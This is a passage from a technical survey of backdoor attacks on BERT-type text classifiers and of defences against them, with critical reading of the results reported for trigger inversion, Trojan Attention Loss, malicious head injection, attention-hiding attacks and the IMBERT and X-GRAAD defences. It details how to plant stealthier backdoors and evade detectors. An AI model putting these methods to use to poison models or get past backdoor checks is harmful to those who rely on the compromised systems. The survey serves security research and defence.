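AttenTD's AUC had been between 0.94 and 0.97 in 2022. Lyu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the attention signal and inefficient computation. The word list is another likely cause, since some of the new triggers were phrases and sentences. The architectures had also changed from BERT to its relatives RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, while AttenTD kept its default settings. The test can't separate these causes, but it makes the 2022 accuracy a less reliable estimate of how AttenTD would perform on unfamiliar models. The abstract of Lyu's 2025 dissertation still describes AttenTD and TABDet as robust detectors.

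TABDet also depends on a list of candidate triggers, but its list works better because it comes from five-word sequences in Google Books instead of a lexicon of opinion words, and because a candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the TrojAI text classifiers, the full trigger reduced accuracy from 0.97 to 0.02, and two words from a longer trigger reduced it to 0.20. This also supports AttenTD's assumption that parts of a phrase trigger can have an effect alone. With 24,267 two-word candidates instead of the five-word ones, TABDet's AUC on text classifiers fell from 0.98 to 0.78. The two lists differ in both size and phrase length, so either could have caused the drop. TABDet still can't detect triggers that consist of a writing style.

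### Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation

Trying every possible phrase is impossible. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens yields more than three quadrillion sequences of three. Trigger inversion methods therefore try to calculate a trigger from the model itself. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, write the quantity to minimise as

L(t) = average of −log p(target label | x with t inserted)

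over clean texts x that belong to another class. A low value means that t makes the model give the target label almost every time. The defender doesn't know the target label either, and so repeats the search for each one.

Gradient descent needs small steps, which words don't allow. PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from 2022, get round this by replacing the unknown word with a mixture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes their common idea. Each trigger position has a weight for every word in the vocabulary, and the model receives the weighted sum of the word vectors:

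e = Σᵥ mᵥ Eᵥ

Here Eᵥ is the vector of word v and mᵥ is its weight. The weights can change gradually, so the gradient indicates which words' weights to increase. The search should end with nearly all the weight on one word, because a mixture of hundreds of words might change the label without matching any text an attacker could type.

DBS encourages this by adjusting the temperature T in mᵥ = softmax(zᵥ/T). For two words with scores z of 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but the first weight exceeds 0.9999 at T = 0.1. Changing T during the search lets DBS try mixtures of words and then converge on actual words.

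PICCOLO adds a second check after the search, much as AttenTD does. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), backdoored models are unusually good at distinguishing inputs that contain a few particular words, and PICCOLO tests whether a model is this sensitive to the words its search recovered. The report compares this sensitivity with the special attention that Transformers pay to some words, but the check doesn't require an attention head to focus on them. PICCOLO's evaluation covered 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored, and DBS's covered about 1,700.

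Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO and DBS on 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers. PICCOLO correctly classified 96% of the clean models and 81% of the backdoored ones, while DBS correctly classified 83% and 69%. PICCOLO's average of 88.5% is close to the AUC of 0.87 that another team measured in the TABDet study on models from the same competition round.

It didn't carry over to new models. Yan and colleagues trained backdoored RoBERTa classifiers on SST-2 and on hate speech, and PICCOLO detected almost none of the SST-2 backdoors even with ordinary training settings. They then varied how hard the attacker trained the model:

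- In conservative training, the attacker uses few poisoned samples and a low learning rate, and stops as soon as the backdoor works 70% of the time. For one sentence trigger, this left the loss L at the real trigger at about 5.0, compared with 0.6 for ordinary training. A search that finds the trigger may then not recognise it as one.
- In aggressive training, the attacker uses a high learning rate and continues for 200 rounds through the data. The model then responds to the exact trigger but hardly to anything near it, so the gradient gives the search no direction.

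Each strategy made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons, some of which used a detector based on statistics of the model's weights. Yan and colleagues did not test AttenTD. Its search doesn't follow a gradient, so aggressive training should not harm it in the same way, but a trigger that works only 70% of the time would fail AttenTD's 90% label check.

Triggers without fixed words are difficult for both approaches. *CLIBE* (2024) found that when the trigger is grammatical, inversion depends heavily on which clean sentences the defender uses, and that samples poisoned with a stylistic trigger contain no frequent phrase to recover. *LMSanitator* reports that PICCOLO rarely converged on backdoors planted in a pre-trained model before it was fine-tuned for a task.

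In the newest of these studies, Li and colleagues examined the opposite problem, in which a search finds influential words unrelated to the backdoor. They fine-tuned another Flan-T5-small on IMDB after poisoning 0.5% of the negative reviews with the trigger "Tell me seriously." and the target label "positive". The attack success rate was 100%. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how far each moved negative reviews towards "positive", the top ten included "Effective" and "infectious", while "seriously" came 830th.

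AttenTD's lexicon partly avoids this problem by leaving out sentiment words, which limits the search but also protects against false alarms. Such lists rarely exist for other tasks. Letting the model choose which words to exclude doesn't solve the problem either. This model gave "seriously" alone a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive, so it would have excluded part of the real trigger.

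Li and colleagues instead add a penalty to the search. If φ(x) is an internal vector for text x, the penalty for a candidate z is the average cosine similarity between

φ(x with z) − φ(x) and φ(x′) − φ(x)

where x is a negative review and x′ a positive one. The first difference is the change that z causes, and the second is the direction from a negative review to a positive one. "Effective" moves the vector in roughly that direction and gets a penalty of 0.327, while "seriously" gets 0.100. With the penalty included, "seriously" rises from 830th place to second.

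The published ranking places "infectious" above "MUST" although "infectious" does worse on both parts of the score, so it contains an error or an unexplained step. The ranking also comes from a single model, but Li and colleagues report accurate detection and recovery of real triggers for several tasks and model architectures. Their method uses internal vectors and output probabilities, not attention weights.

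## Attacks that train heads to attend to the trigger

If backdoored models concentrate attention on the trigger, rewarding that concentration during training might make a backdoor easier to learn. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues tested this idea with Trojan Attention Loss (TAL). With clean labels and a poisoning rate of 1%, TAL raised the attack success rate (ASR) of a one-word trigger in BERT from 0.218 to 1.000. TAL helped much less when the trigger was a grammatical structure or a writing style. With dirty labels, the one-word trigger had an ASR of 0.999 without TAL.

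The group first presented TAL at a workshop in May 2023, in *Backdoor Attacks Against Transformers with Attention Enhancement* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). In the slides, they call the step from observation to attack "reverse thinking". TAL requires more access than ordinary poisoning because the attacker has to control the training to add a term to the loss, which someone who can only add examples to a dataset can't do.

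### The loss term by term

The attacker trains the model on the sum of three losses:

L = L_clean + L_poisoned + L_TAL

The first two are the usual classification losses on ordinary and poisoned examples. The third is

L_TAL = −(1/P) Σₓ (1/(nH)) Σₕ Σᵢ Aᵢₜ⁽ʰ⁾(x)

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, x is one of them, n is its length in tokens and H is the number of chosen heads. Aᵢₜ⁽ʰ⁾(x) is the attention weight that token i gives the trigger t in head h. The formula averages this weight over the n tokens, then over the H heads and then over the poisoned examples. Because of the minus sign, a higher average lowers the loss, which training minimises.

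Suppose two chosen heads have mean trigger weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in a poisoned example. The loss term is −(0.2 + 0.8)/2 = −0.5. Two heads with weights of 0.5 each would give the same value, because the term depends on the total trigger weight and not on how it is divided among the heads. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when every token in every chosen head attends only to the trigger. If the trigger has several tokens, their weights are added.

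TAL's effect on a head is weak at first, strongest when the trigger has half the attention, and almost gone once the head attends to little else. If the trigger has weight a in some row, a small increase in its score raises that weight by a(1 − a) times the increase. This factor is 0.038 at a weight of 0.04, 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.0099 at 0.99.

Lyu and colleagues choose the heads at random in every layer, whereas the drifting heads in an ordinary backdoored BERT are mostly in the last three layers. The loss term doesn't apply to clean examples, so the chosen heads can still serve other functions on ordinary text.

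### Ten attacks with and without TAL

Lyu and colleagues added TAL to ten existing attacks and kept each attack's own triggers and settings. They attacked BERT and two of its relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on sentiment, toxic language and news topics. Each result is the average of three training runs. The ten attacks fall into three groups:

- BadNets and AddSent insert a rare word or a fixed sentence.
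- EP, RIPPLES, layerwise poisoning, POR and NeuBA also interfere with particular parts of the model, such as the trigger's input vector or the vectors that the model outputs.
- TrojanLM hides chosen words in a fluent sentence, while Synbkd and Stylebkd use a grammatical structure and a biblical style.

The table shows the results for BERT on SST-2, with clean labels and a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Attack | ASR without TAL | ASR with TAL | Clean accuracy without TAL | Clean accuracy with TAL |
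|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.218 | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.912 |
| AddSent | 0.576 | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| EP | 0.885 | 0.995 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| RIPPLES | 0.145 | 0.999 | 0.901 | 0.893 |
| Layerwise poisoning | 0.601 | 0.945 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| POR | 0.195 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| NeuBA | 0.221 | 1.000 | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| TrojanLM | 0.606 | 0.996 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Synbkd (syntax) | 0.361 | 0.439 | 0.915 | 0.898 |
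| Stylebkd (style) | 0.384 | 0.491 | 0.901 | 0.885 |

A clean model gets about 9% of these sentences wrong, so an attack success rate of 0.145 or 0.2 is only a little above ordinary error. In four of the ten attacks, Trojan Attention Loss (TAL) made a backdoor that had barely worked succeed almost every time. The syntax and style attacks gained the least and lost the most clean accuracy, about 1.6 points each.

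With dirty labels, six of the ten attacks, including BadNets, already had an attack success rate of at least 0.986 without TAL, so it could improve them only slightly. TAL raised the syntax attack's rate from 0.608 to 0.678 and the style attack's from 0.609 to 0.742.

This limits TAL's practical value. Clean labels protect an attacker whose data someone might inspect, but an attacker who runs the training may never have to show the data to anyone. Such an attacker could use dirty labels and get an almost perfect one-word backdoor at the same 1% poisoning rate. Lyu and colleagues justify low poisoning rates by arguing that a high rate shifts a model's predictions towards the target class, which a user might notice. But that doesn't give an attacker a reason to keep the labels of the poisoned examples correct.

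The syntax and style results may follow from the formula, which needs a trigger token t that a grammatical structure doesn't have. If the attacker counted every word of the sentence as part of the trigger, the combined weight in each row would be 1 however the head distributed its attention. TAL would then always be −1 and would not affect training. Lyu and colleagues explain how they handle a trigger sentence, but not which tokens they reward when the trigger is a style or a structure.

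The gain for style triggers is larger in some settings. In RoBERTa, the style attack's ASR on SST-2 rose from 0.366 to 0.748. In BERT, its ASR on the longer IMDB reviews rose from 0.842 to 0.942, but clean accuracy fell by three points.

### Other tasks and faster learning

On toxic language, with clean labels and 1% poisoning, TAL raised the attack success rate in BERT from 0.124 to 1.000 for BadNets and from 0.062 to 1.000 for NeuBA. Layerwise poisoning reached only 0.329 with TAL, and the syntax and style attacks each gained less than two percentage points. On news topics there was less room for improvement, because BadNets already reached 0.868 without TAL. Some results in RoBERTa were also poor. On SST-2, for example, POR rose only from 0.156 to 0.414, while clean accuracy fell from 0.938 to 0.804.

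Training time provides more direct evidence that TAL makes a backdoor easier to learn. Lyu and colleagues counted the passes through the data that a BERT model needed to reach an ASR of 0.90 while keeping at least 95% of a clean model's accuracy. With dirty labels on SST-2, BadNets needed four passes without TAL and two with it. With clean labels, BadNets failed to meet these thresholds within 50 passes without TAL, but met them in two with it. For EP, TAL reduced the number of passes from about 26 to fewer than 4.

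The EP attack changes only the trigger word's input vector. If Lyu and colleagues kept to this when they added TAL, the heads' own matrices never changed, so the extra attention to the trigger must have come from a new input vector whose keys fit the existing queries better. Turning a key towards the component that the queries share would have this effect.

An experiment with a poisoning rate of 90% supports this reading of EP. At that rate, BadNets had a clean accuracy of 0.500 with or without TAL, so the model presumably gave every sentence the same label, and its ASR of 1.000 is not evidence that the trigger worked. EP with TAL kept a clean accuracy of 0.916, which is expected if sentences without the trigger pass through an unaltered model.

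### How success depends on the attention forced onto the trigger

Most of the evidence on attention in backdoored BERTs compares models after training. TAL allows an experiment in which the researcher sets the amount of attention and then observes the backdoor. Lyu and colleagues ran three versions of it, using BadNets with clean labels and 1% poisoning on SST-2:

- They varied the share of attention that TAL forces onto the trigger in the chosen heads. The ASR rose as this share rose, and the attack worked well above 0.6.
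- They multiplied the TAL term by a factor between 0, which leaves ordinary poisoning, and 1, the standard setting. Anything above about 0.1 was enough for an effective attack.
- They varied the number of chosen heads from 2 to 12, which made little difference.

The first result matters most for the question of cause. Forcing more attention onto the trigger made the backdoor form more reliably, so concentrated attention can help a backdoor form. This doesn't show that every backdoor needs it. Dirty-label BadNets works almost perfectly without TAL, and some of the backdoored models from 2022 had no hijacking head.

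Trojan Attention Loss (TAL) probably helps most in clean-label attacks, where the classification loss alone does little to train the model to use the trigger. TAL directly trains heads to attend to it. Once several heads copy the trigger's vector into every token's representation, the model can easily learn to associate the trigger with the target label.

TAL changes attention, but it also identifies the trigger token during training. Another loss that singled out this token might work just as well, and Lyu and colleagues did not test one, which is a weakness of the experiment. Their first result counts partly against this alternative, because a low attention target also singles out the trigger, yet it produced a weaker attack. But the attack may have been weaker because a low target provides a weaker training signal.

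### Forcing attention in a single layer

Lyu and colleagues also applied TAL to one layer at a time, for three attacks on BERT with clean labels.

| ASR | No TAL | TAL in layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.218 | 0.514 | 0.484 | 0.687 | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.696 | 0.491 | 1.000 |
| EP | 0.885 | 0.154 | 0.209 | 0.235 | 0.372 | 0.772 | 0.434 | 0.456 | 0.995 |
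| TrojanLM | 0.606 | 0.295 | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.806 | 0.729 | 0.815 | 0.656 | 0.996 |

The TAL paper concludes that an attacker should apply the loss to all layers. For BadNets, applying TAL to any single layer worked better than not using it, but layers 8 and 9 helped more than the last two. This differs from the pattern without TAL, where the heads that drift toward the trigger are concentrated in the last three layers. Layer 12 is at a disadvantage if the classifier uses only [CLS], because only the [CLS] row of each head's attention matrix in that layer then affects the prediction.

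Results for the other two attacks show that extra attention to the trigger helps only in the right parts of the network. For EP, applying TAL to any single layer gave a lower ASR than not using it, and for TrojanLM this was true of six of the twelve layers. Lyu and colleagues do not discuss these drops. Perhaps TAL pulled the trigger's vector in a direction that suited one layer's heads but not the label. The runs may also have differed in length, which would matter for EP because it needed about 26 passes through the data without TAL.

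### Input filters

Lyu and colleagues tested two defenses from 2021 that try to stop backdoors by filtering the text that goes into the model. ONION uses a separate language model to measure perplexity, which is high when a text contains unexpected words. It deletes words whose removal lowers the perplexity. RAP adds a rare word to the input, whose vector has been tuned to lower the model's confidence in the target class. The confidence falls less in a poisoned sample because the trigger keeps it high.

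The table gives the ASR of the TAL versions on SST-2, with clean labels and 1% poisoning.

| Attack with TAL | No filter | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| AddSent | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| RIPPLES | 0.999 | 0.184 | 1.000 |
| Layerwise poisoning | 0.945 | 0.311 | 0.744 |
| POR | 1.000 | 0.121 | 0.154 |
| NeuBA | 1.000 | 0.168 | 0.181 |
| TrojanLM | 0.996 | 0.560 | 0.996 |
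| Synbkd (syntax) | 0.439 | 0.469 | 0.418 |
| Stylebkd (style) | 0.491 | 0.514 | 0.484 |

ONION stopped most attacks that insert a rare word or symbol, but it barely affected AddSent, which inserts a sentence in which no single word is odd. ONION also lowered clean accuracy by about four points. RAP missed BadNets entirely, but TAL did not cause this, because RAP also missed dirty-label BadNets without TAL.

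Lyu and colleagues conclude that TAL doesn't make an attack easier to filter, since it leaves the triggers unchanged. That argument applies to ONION, which doesn't use the attacked model. But RAP measures the model's behaviour, so TAL could have changed its results. It may have done so in the dirty-label NeuBA attack, where ASR under RAP was 0.293 without TAL and 0.563 with it.

Detectors that examine the whole model did no better. Lyu and colleagues tried AttenTD, whose word list lacked most of the triggers, and T-Miner, whose accuracy was between 0.42 and 0.58.

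### What remains visible

Lyu and colleagues also looked for signs of TAL in the models' attention to clean text. They compared the heads' average entropy on 80 clean sentences, and their attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation. Neither measure clearly separated TAL models from clean ones, as one would expect, because the TAL term applies only to poisoned examples.

In the 2025 dissertation, Lyu describes TAL as improving an attack's "efficiency and stealth". The attack is stealthier in that it uses fewer poisoned examples, those examples have correct labels, and attention on clean text stays normal. On poisoned text, however, TAL makes the attack more conspicuous because it strengthens the pattern that attention-based detectors look for.

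### GPT-2 and hospital notes

In a smaller trial, Lyu and colleagues used GPT-2 as a classifier and tested five attacks on the three tasks, with clean labels and a 1% poisoning rate.

| ASR without / with TAL | Sentiment | Toxic language | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.403 / 0.965 | 0.112 / 0.798 | 0.672 / 0.886 |
| AddSent | 0.415 / 0.994 | 0.696 / 0.862 | 0.683 / 0.818 |
| EP | 0.481 / 0.697 | 0.373 / 0.555 | 0.138 / 0.374 |
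| Stylebkd (style) | 0.610 / 0.702 | 0.431 / 0.498 | 0.263 / 0.240 |
| Synbkd (syntax) | 0.356 / 0.513 | 0.531 / 0.708 | 0.962 / 0.977 |

TAL raised the ASR in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but inserted triggers didn't become as reliable as in BERT, possibly because a token in GPT-2 can't attend to later tokens. If the trigger is the sixth of ten tokens, only the last five tokens can attend to it, so the formula's average over all ten can't exceed 0.5. Some of the models were also poor classifiers. On sentiment, the syntax attack had a clean accuracy of 0.833 with TAL and 0.914 without it, while the BadNets model without TAL had only 0.816.

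*BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) applied the same loss to four BERT-type models that predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die. The ASR was between 0.88 and 0.91, and performance on clean notes stayed close to that of the clean models. The paper reports no attack without TAL, so the experiment shows that such models are vulnerable but not that TAL helped. The clean accuracy of about 0.89 in one test is also weak evidence of good performance, because 88% of the patients in the test set survived and a model that always predicted survival would do almost as well.

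### Replacing a head without retraining

In *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues replace heads that the victim model hardly needs, rather than training its existing heads to respond to a trigger. To choose which heads to replace, they switch off the same-numbered head in every layer, along with the parts of the network that belong to it, and find the number whose removal reduces accuracy least. They then replace those heads with a small one-head Transformer that they have trained separately to recognise the trigger. The victim model needs no further training.

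The replacement works as a separate channel from the input to the output. It should stay inactive on clean text. When the trigger appears, the replacement adds an amount a to the target class's score and leaves the other scores unchanged. If a exceeds the gap between the target class's original score and the highest score, the model predicts the target class.

A standard layer rescales each token's whole vector at once, which would mix the new channel with the rest, so Zhao and colleagues rescale three parts of the vector separately. An ordinary BERT has no such step, which makes their description of the architecture as unchanged doubtful.

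| Model and data | ASR (%) | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Poisoned samples that STRIP missed (%) | Poisoned samples that RAP missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 99.67 | −1.53 | 27.0 | 69.2 |
| BERT-base, news topics | 99.89 | −1.21 | 34.0 | 72.7 |
| Smaller BERT, SST-2 | 100 | −10.7 | 49.5 | 73.4 |
| Smaller BERT, news topics | 100 | −9.02 | 99.2 | 68.7 |

The smaller BERT has 8 heads per layer instead of 12, so each head makes up a larger share of the model. On SST-2, removing the head alone lowered the smaller model's score by 9.72 points, which accounts for most of the total drop.

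According to the abstract, the attack bypasses four defences, but the results for text are less clear. The defence STRIP mixes an input with other texts and flags it if the predicted label hardly varies. On SST-2, it caught 73% of the poisoned samples for BERT-base, with a threshold meant to reject only 1% of clean ones. Zhao and colleagues tested another defence, Neural Cleanse, only on images.

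The fourth defense, fine-pruning, switches off neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. After pruning, BERT-base on SST-2 had an ASR of 77.3%, but its clean accuracy was 49.19%, no better than guessing between the two labels, so the ASR is weak evidence of whether the backdoor survived. The paper reports the same two figures for BERT-base on news topics, which suggests a copying error. Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that fine-tuning can't remove the backdoor, but they did not test this on a model.

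They tested no attention-based defence and did not measure the new head's attention weights. Because the channel is isolated, information about a trigger elsewhere in the sentence can reach the channel's final [CLS] vector only through the new head, so that head must give the trigger some attention. It is unknown whether the head would qualify as a hijacking head. The attack would affect at most one head per layer, while an ordinary backdoored BERT has about two dozen drifting heads, so a detector that counts such heads might miss the attack.

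Attackers may also edit weights without training any new component. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) had language models write backdoors into another model's weights. In one case the changes were concentrated in the last attention module, but comparing weights can't establish that these changes cause the backdoor.

### Attacks that hide their attention

No published attack on text classifiers appears to train the model so that its attention to the trigger is hard to notice. The nearest example is an attack on models that generate images from text. In these models, each word of the prompt has an attention map over the image, and a trigger tends to make all the words' maps look alike. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that trains the text encoder so that the maps for poisoned prompts resemble those for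 ordinary ones. The attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, and two detectors based on attention maps flagged only 3.0% and 0.5% of the poisoned prompts, compared with 88.75% and 78.75% for an earlier attack.

Attention training may not fully explain the low detection rates. Zhang and colleagues also used grammatical structures as triggers, and another earlier attack, EvilEdit, had detection rates of only 4% and 1% without attention training, though it succeeded less often.

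Researchers who design defences have simulated attackers themselves and found unusual attention harder to hide. In *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a version of EvilEdit that avoids the attention pattern used for detection had an attack success rate (ASR) of 56%, down from 80%, and detection became only slightly less accurate. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) simulated attackers who penalise unusual attention in models that take both images and text. In the simplest version, three attacks had an ASR of at least 98.4% without the defence and between 0% and 7.4% with it. A stricter penalty reduced one attack's ASR to 52.7% even without the defence.

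The 2026 paper concludes that a backdoor can't fully hide its attention pattern and still work. Zhang and colleagues' result casts doubt on this as a general rule, and a real attacker may be more resourceful than one simulated by a defender. None of these experiments involves a BERT classifier.

An attacker could also place the trigger where attention is already high. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) does this in language models trained to forget certain material, using a trigger that brings the material back. The attack depended much more on whether the trigger's position matched the attention sinks near the start of the text than on the trigger's meaning. This placement was meant to make the backdoor effective, not to hide it. However, a trigger at a sink would attract heavy attention even in a clean model, so a detector would have a smaller difference between clean and backdoored models to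 measure.

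## Finding the trigger word in a single input

A defender who has to use a suspect classifier can leave the model unchanged and check each input for a single token that dominates the prediction. In a 2023 comparison, gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to each token, were much better than attention at finding inserted trigger words, even though triggers draw unusual attention in backdoored BERTs. A 2025 defence multiplies the two signals, with a reported attack success rate (ASR) of zero in BERT against triggers such as "cf", though that figure is questionable.

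### Gradients and attention in IMBERT

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMBERT*, compared two ways of ranking the tokens in an input:

- The gradient version computes the loss as if the model's own prediction were correct. It scores each token by the length of the loss gradient with respect to that token's input vector.
- The attention version scores each token by the average attention weight it receives, over all rows and all heads of the last layer.

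Researchers planted backdoors in BERT, using either rare words (one, three or five per text) or a short sentence as the trigger. For a trigger of n tokens, they took the n top-ranked tokens and counted how many belonged to the trigger.

| Top-ranked tokens that belonged to the trigger (%) | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words, gradient | 98.5 | 97.5 | 94.2 |
| Rare words, attention | 56.7 | 60.6 | 35.5 |
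| Sentence, gradient | 73.1 | 59.8 | 76.2 |
| Sentence, attention | 59.9 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

The gradient ranking was almost perfect with rare words, while on news topics nearly two thirds of the tokens that attention picked were ordinary ones. Attention did better than the gradient only for the sentence trigger in tweets. It probably did worse elsewhere partly because [SEP] and punctuation receive a lot of attention without affecting the label. He and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the special tokens from the attention ranking. Using the last layer may also have hurt, since only the [CLS] row may matter there.

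Deleting the tokens that most influence a prediction can remove a trigger, but it can also reduce accuracy on clean text. He and colleagues deleted the top three tokens from every SST-2 input. Ranking tokens by gradient lowered the attack success rate (ASR) for rare-word triggers from 100% to 36.7%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points. Ranking them by attention lowered the ASR only to 70.7% and clean accuracy by 8.3 points. In clean text, the token with the largest gradient is often the word that carries the sentiment. Deletion reduced "a sometimes tedious film" to "a film", and the model got the label wrong.

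Their solution relies on how confident a backdoored model is when it sees the trigger. With two labels, if p is the probability of the predicted label, the gradient of the loss −ln p is

−(1 − p) × the gradient of the gap between the two labels' scores

At p = 0.9999, this factor makes every token's gradient a thousand times smaller than at p = 0.9, but it doesn't change the tokens' ranking. He and colleagues therefore delete a top-ranked token only if its gradient length is below 1. The three largest gradient lengths in "a sometimes tedious film" are 7.1, 4.8 and 3.9, so the sentence stays intact. On SST-2, this rule reduced the loss of clean accuracy to 1.0 point, but the ASR rose to 60.4% because some triggers also had gradient lengths above the limit.

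Always deleting three tokens also limits the method. If the attacker uses one, three and five trigger words equally often, a third of the poisoned samples contain five, and at least two trigger words remain in each of those after deletion. When the researchers supplied the exact number of trigger words, the ASR fell to 12.2%. A clean BERT mislabelled 9.2% of the same sentences, so there was little room for further improvement. Against the sentence trigger, the ordinary version of IMBERT left an ASR of 18.9%, compared with 99.8% for ONION, the perplexity filter.

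### How X-GRAAD scores a token

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, cite the 2022 finding of attention drift as a motivation for their defence, X-GRAAD, which combines both signals. Das and colleagues published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The defence works as follows:

1. It averages the attention matrices of all heads in all layers into one matrix Ā.
2. It adds up column k of Ā to get aₖ, the total attention that token k receives, and subtracts the mean of these totals.
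3. It computes gₖ, the length of the gradient of the predicted label's score with respect to token k's input vector, and divides it by the average ḡ for the sentence.
4. It multiplies the two results, and takes the highest product in the sentence as the sentence's score.
5. If that score exceeds a threshold, it inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious token or tokens and runs the model again.

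The mean in the second step is always 1, because each of the n rows of Ā sums to 1 and n tokens share the total. The score of a token is therefore

(aₖ − 1) × gₖ/ḡ

The numbers below are invented for a sentence of ten tokens.

| Token | Attention received | Gradient relative to average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2.6 | 3 | 1.6 × 3 = 4.8 |
| [SEP] | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "brilliant" | 0.55 | 2 | −0.45 × 2 = −0.9 |

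[SEP] would rank first on attention alone, but its small gradient brings its score close to zero. "Brilliant" has a fairly large gradient but scores below zero because it receives less attention than average. A trigger with attention below 1 would also score below zero and be missed, however strongly the label depended on it.

The defender needs clean examples to set the threshold. For most models, Das and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores on clean validation text, so X-GRAAD flags about one clean input in twenty. If one input in a thousand contains a trigger, it will flag about fifty clean inputs for each poisoned one. These false alarms matter less than they would in a filter that rejects text, because X-GRAAD alters the flagged input and still classifies it. A false alarm does harm only if the alteration changes the label. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that reuses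 one set of weights in every layer, the scores were lower and closer together. Das and colleagues set the threshold for ALBERT at the 65th percentile, so X-GRAAD alters about 35% of clean inputs.

### Special tokens and the average over heads

The published formula takes the maximum over all tokens, and Das and colleagues don't mention an exception for [CLS] or [SEP]. If either scores highest, changing a character in it makes no sense and leaves the trigger in place. The gradient usually keeps [SEP] from scoring highest, provided that [SEP] has little influence on the label. [CLS] is a greater risk because its input has a direct residual path to the classifier, so both its gradient and the attention it receives could be large. In the published examples, trigger words such as "tq" and "mn" score highest, so either the code leaves out the special tokens or they rarely have the top score.

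Long texts make the problem worse because the total attention grows with the number of tokens. If [SEP] gets 30% of the attention in a 200-token review, it receives a total of 60. Even with a tenth of the average gradient, it scores 5.9, more than the trigger's 4.8 in the short example. A trigger with the same share of attention in the longer text would also score higher and could still rank first, but a single threshold would be easier to exceed in long texts than in short ones.

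Averaging over all heads means the defender doesn't have to choose heads, but it weakens the signal. In the 2023 measurements, triggers in a backdoored BERT received an average weight of 0.125 in sentences of about 25 tokens, or about 3.1 in total, while the same words received about 1.05 in clean models. This difference is large enough for X-GRAAD to use. However, Lyu attributes the strongest concentration to a small set of heads, and X-GRAAD could miss a backdoor with very few such heads. In a BERT with 144 heads, if one head gives the trigger a weight of 0.89 and the others all give it an even share, the total rises from 1 to only 1.15. If the trigger's gradient were also three times the average, it would score 0.44. It would take about fourteen such heads to reach a total of 3.1.

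### Results by attack and model

Das and colleagues tested BadNets, RIPPLES and LWS, an attack that learns which words to substitute into a text. They used three models, including DistilBERT, a version of BERT with fewer layers. Each entry in the table is an average of five runs.

| ASR / clean accuracy with X-GRAAD | SST-2 | IMDB | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNets | 0.000 / 0.923 | 0.000 / 0.913 | 0.000 / 0.941 |
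| BERT, RIPPLES | 0.000 / 0.907 | 0.000 / 0.915 | 0.000 / 0.952 |
| BERT, LWS | 0.000 / 0.930 | 0.000 / 0.910 | 0.000 / 0.938 |
| DistilBERT, BadNets | 0.024 / 0.900 | 0.090 / 0.901 | 0.000 / 0.934 |
| DistilBERT, RIPPLES | 0.000 / 0.884 | 0.002 / 0.902 | 0.000 / 0.943 |
| DistilBERT, LWS | 0.027 / 0.902 | 0.003 / 0.907 | 0.003 / 0.933 |
| ALBERT, BadNets | 0.002 / 0.918 | 0.060 / 0.844 | 0.000 / 0.941 |
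| ALBERT, RIPPLES | 0.013 / 0.903 | 0.001 / 0.914 | 0.004 / 0.935 |
| ALBERT, LWS | 0.201 / 0.815 | 0.004 / 0.921 | 0.004 / 0.943 |

For BERT on SST-2, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 0.149 and 0.444 with PURE, a defence that removes attention heads. It was between 0.122 and 0.153 with ONION, and 1.0 with fine-tuning on clean data.

The ASRs of 0.000 are suspiciously low, given that even the clean BERT tested by He and colleagues mislabelled 9.2% of the SST-2 sentences with rare trigger words. On the usual definition, they would mean that the defended model makes fewer such mistakes than a clean one. The figures would make sense if Das and colleagues left out sentences that the model gets wrong without the trigger, or counted every flagged sample as a failed attack, but they describe neither. Their clean-label test has the same problem, with an ASR of 0.012 after the defence even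 though the model still mislabelled 9% of the poisoned sentences.

ONION's ASR on news topics was between 0.030 and 0.039 for all three models, which is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. X-GRAAD may therefore have no real advantage over ONION there.

The results for ALBERT under LWS on SST-2 are also hard to interpret. Das and colleagues report that clean accuracy rose as they lowered the threshold from the 95th to the 45th percentile. Accuracy was 0.815 at the 65th percentile, so it must have been no higher at the 95th. But at the 95th percentile X-GRAAD should alter only about 5% of clean sentences, so accuracy should stay within about five points of the 0.924 the model had with ONION. Das and colleagues attribute the rise to alterations that push poisoned samples towards the correct class, but this could raise clean accuracy only if the measure included poisoned samples.

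It is also unclear how far the LWS results extend beyond rare words. LWS normally substitutes words of similar meaning, but Das and colleagues describe the triggers in all three attacks as rare words such as "cf" and "mn".

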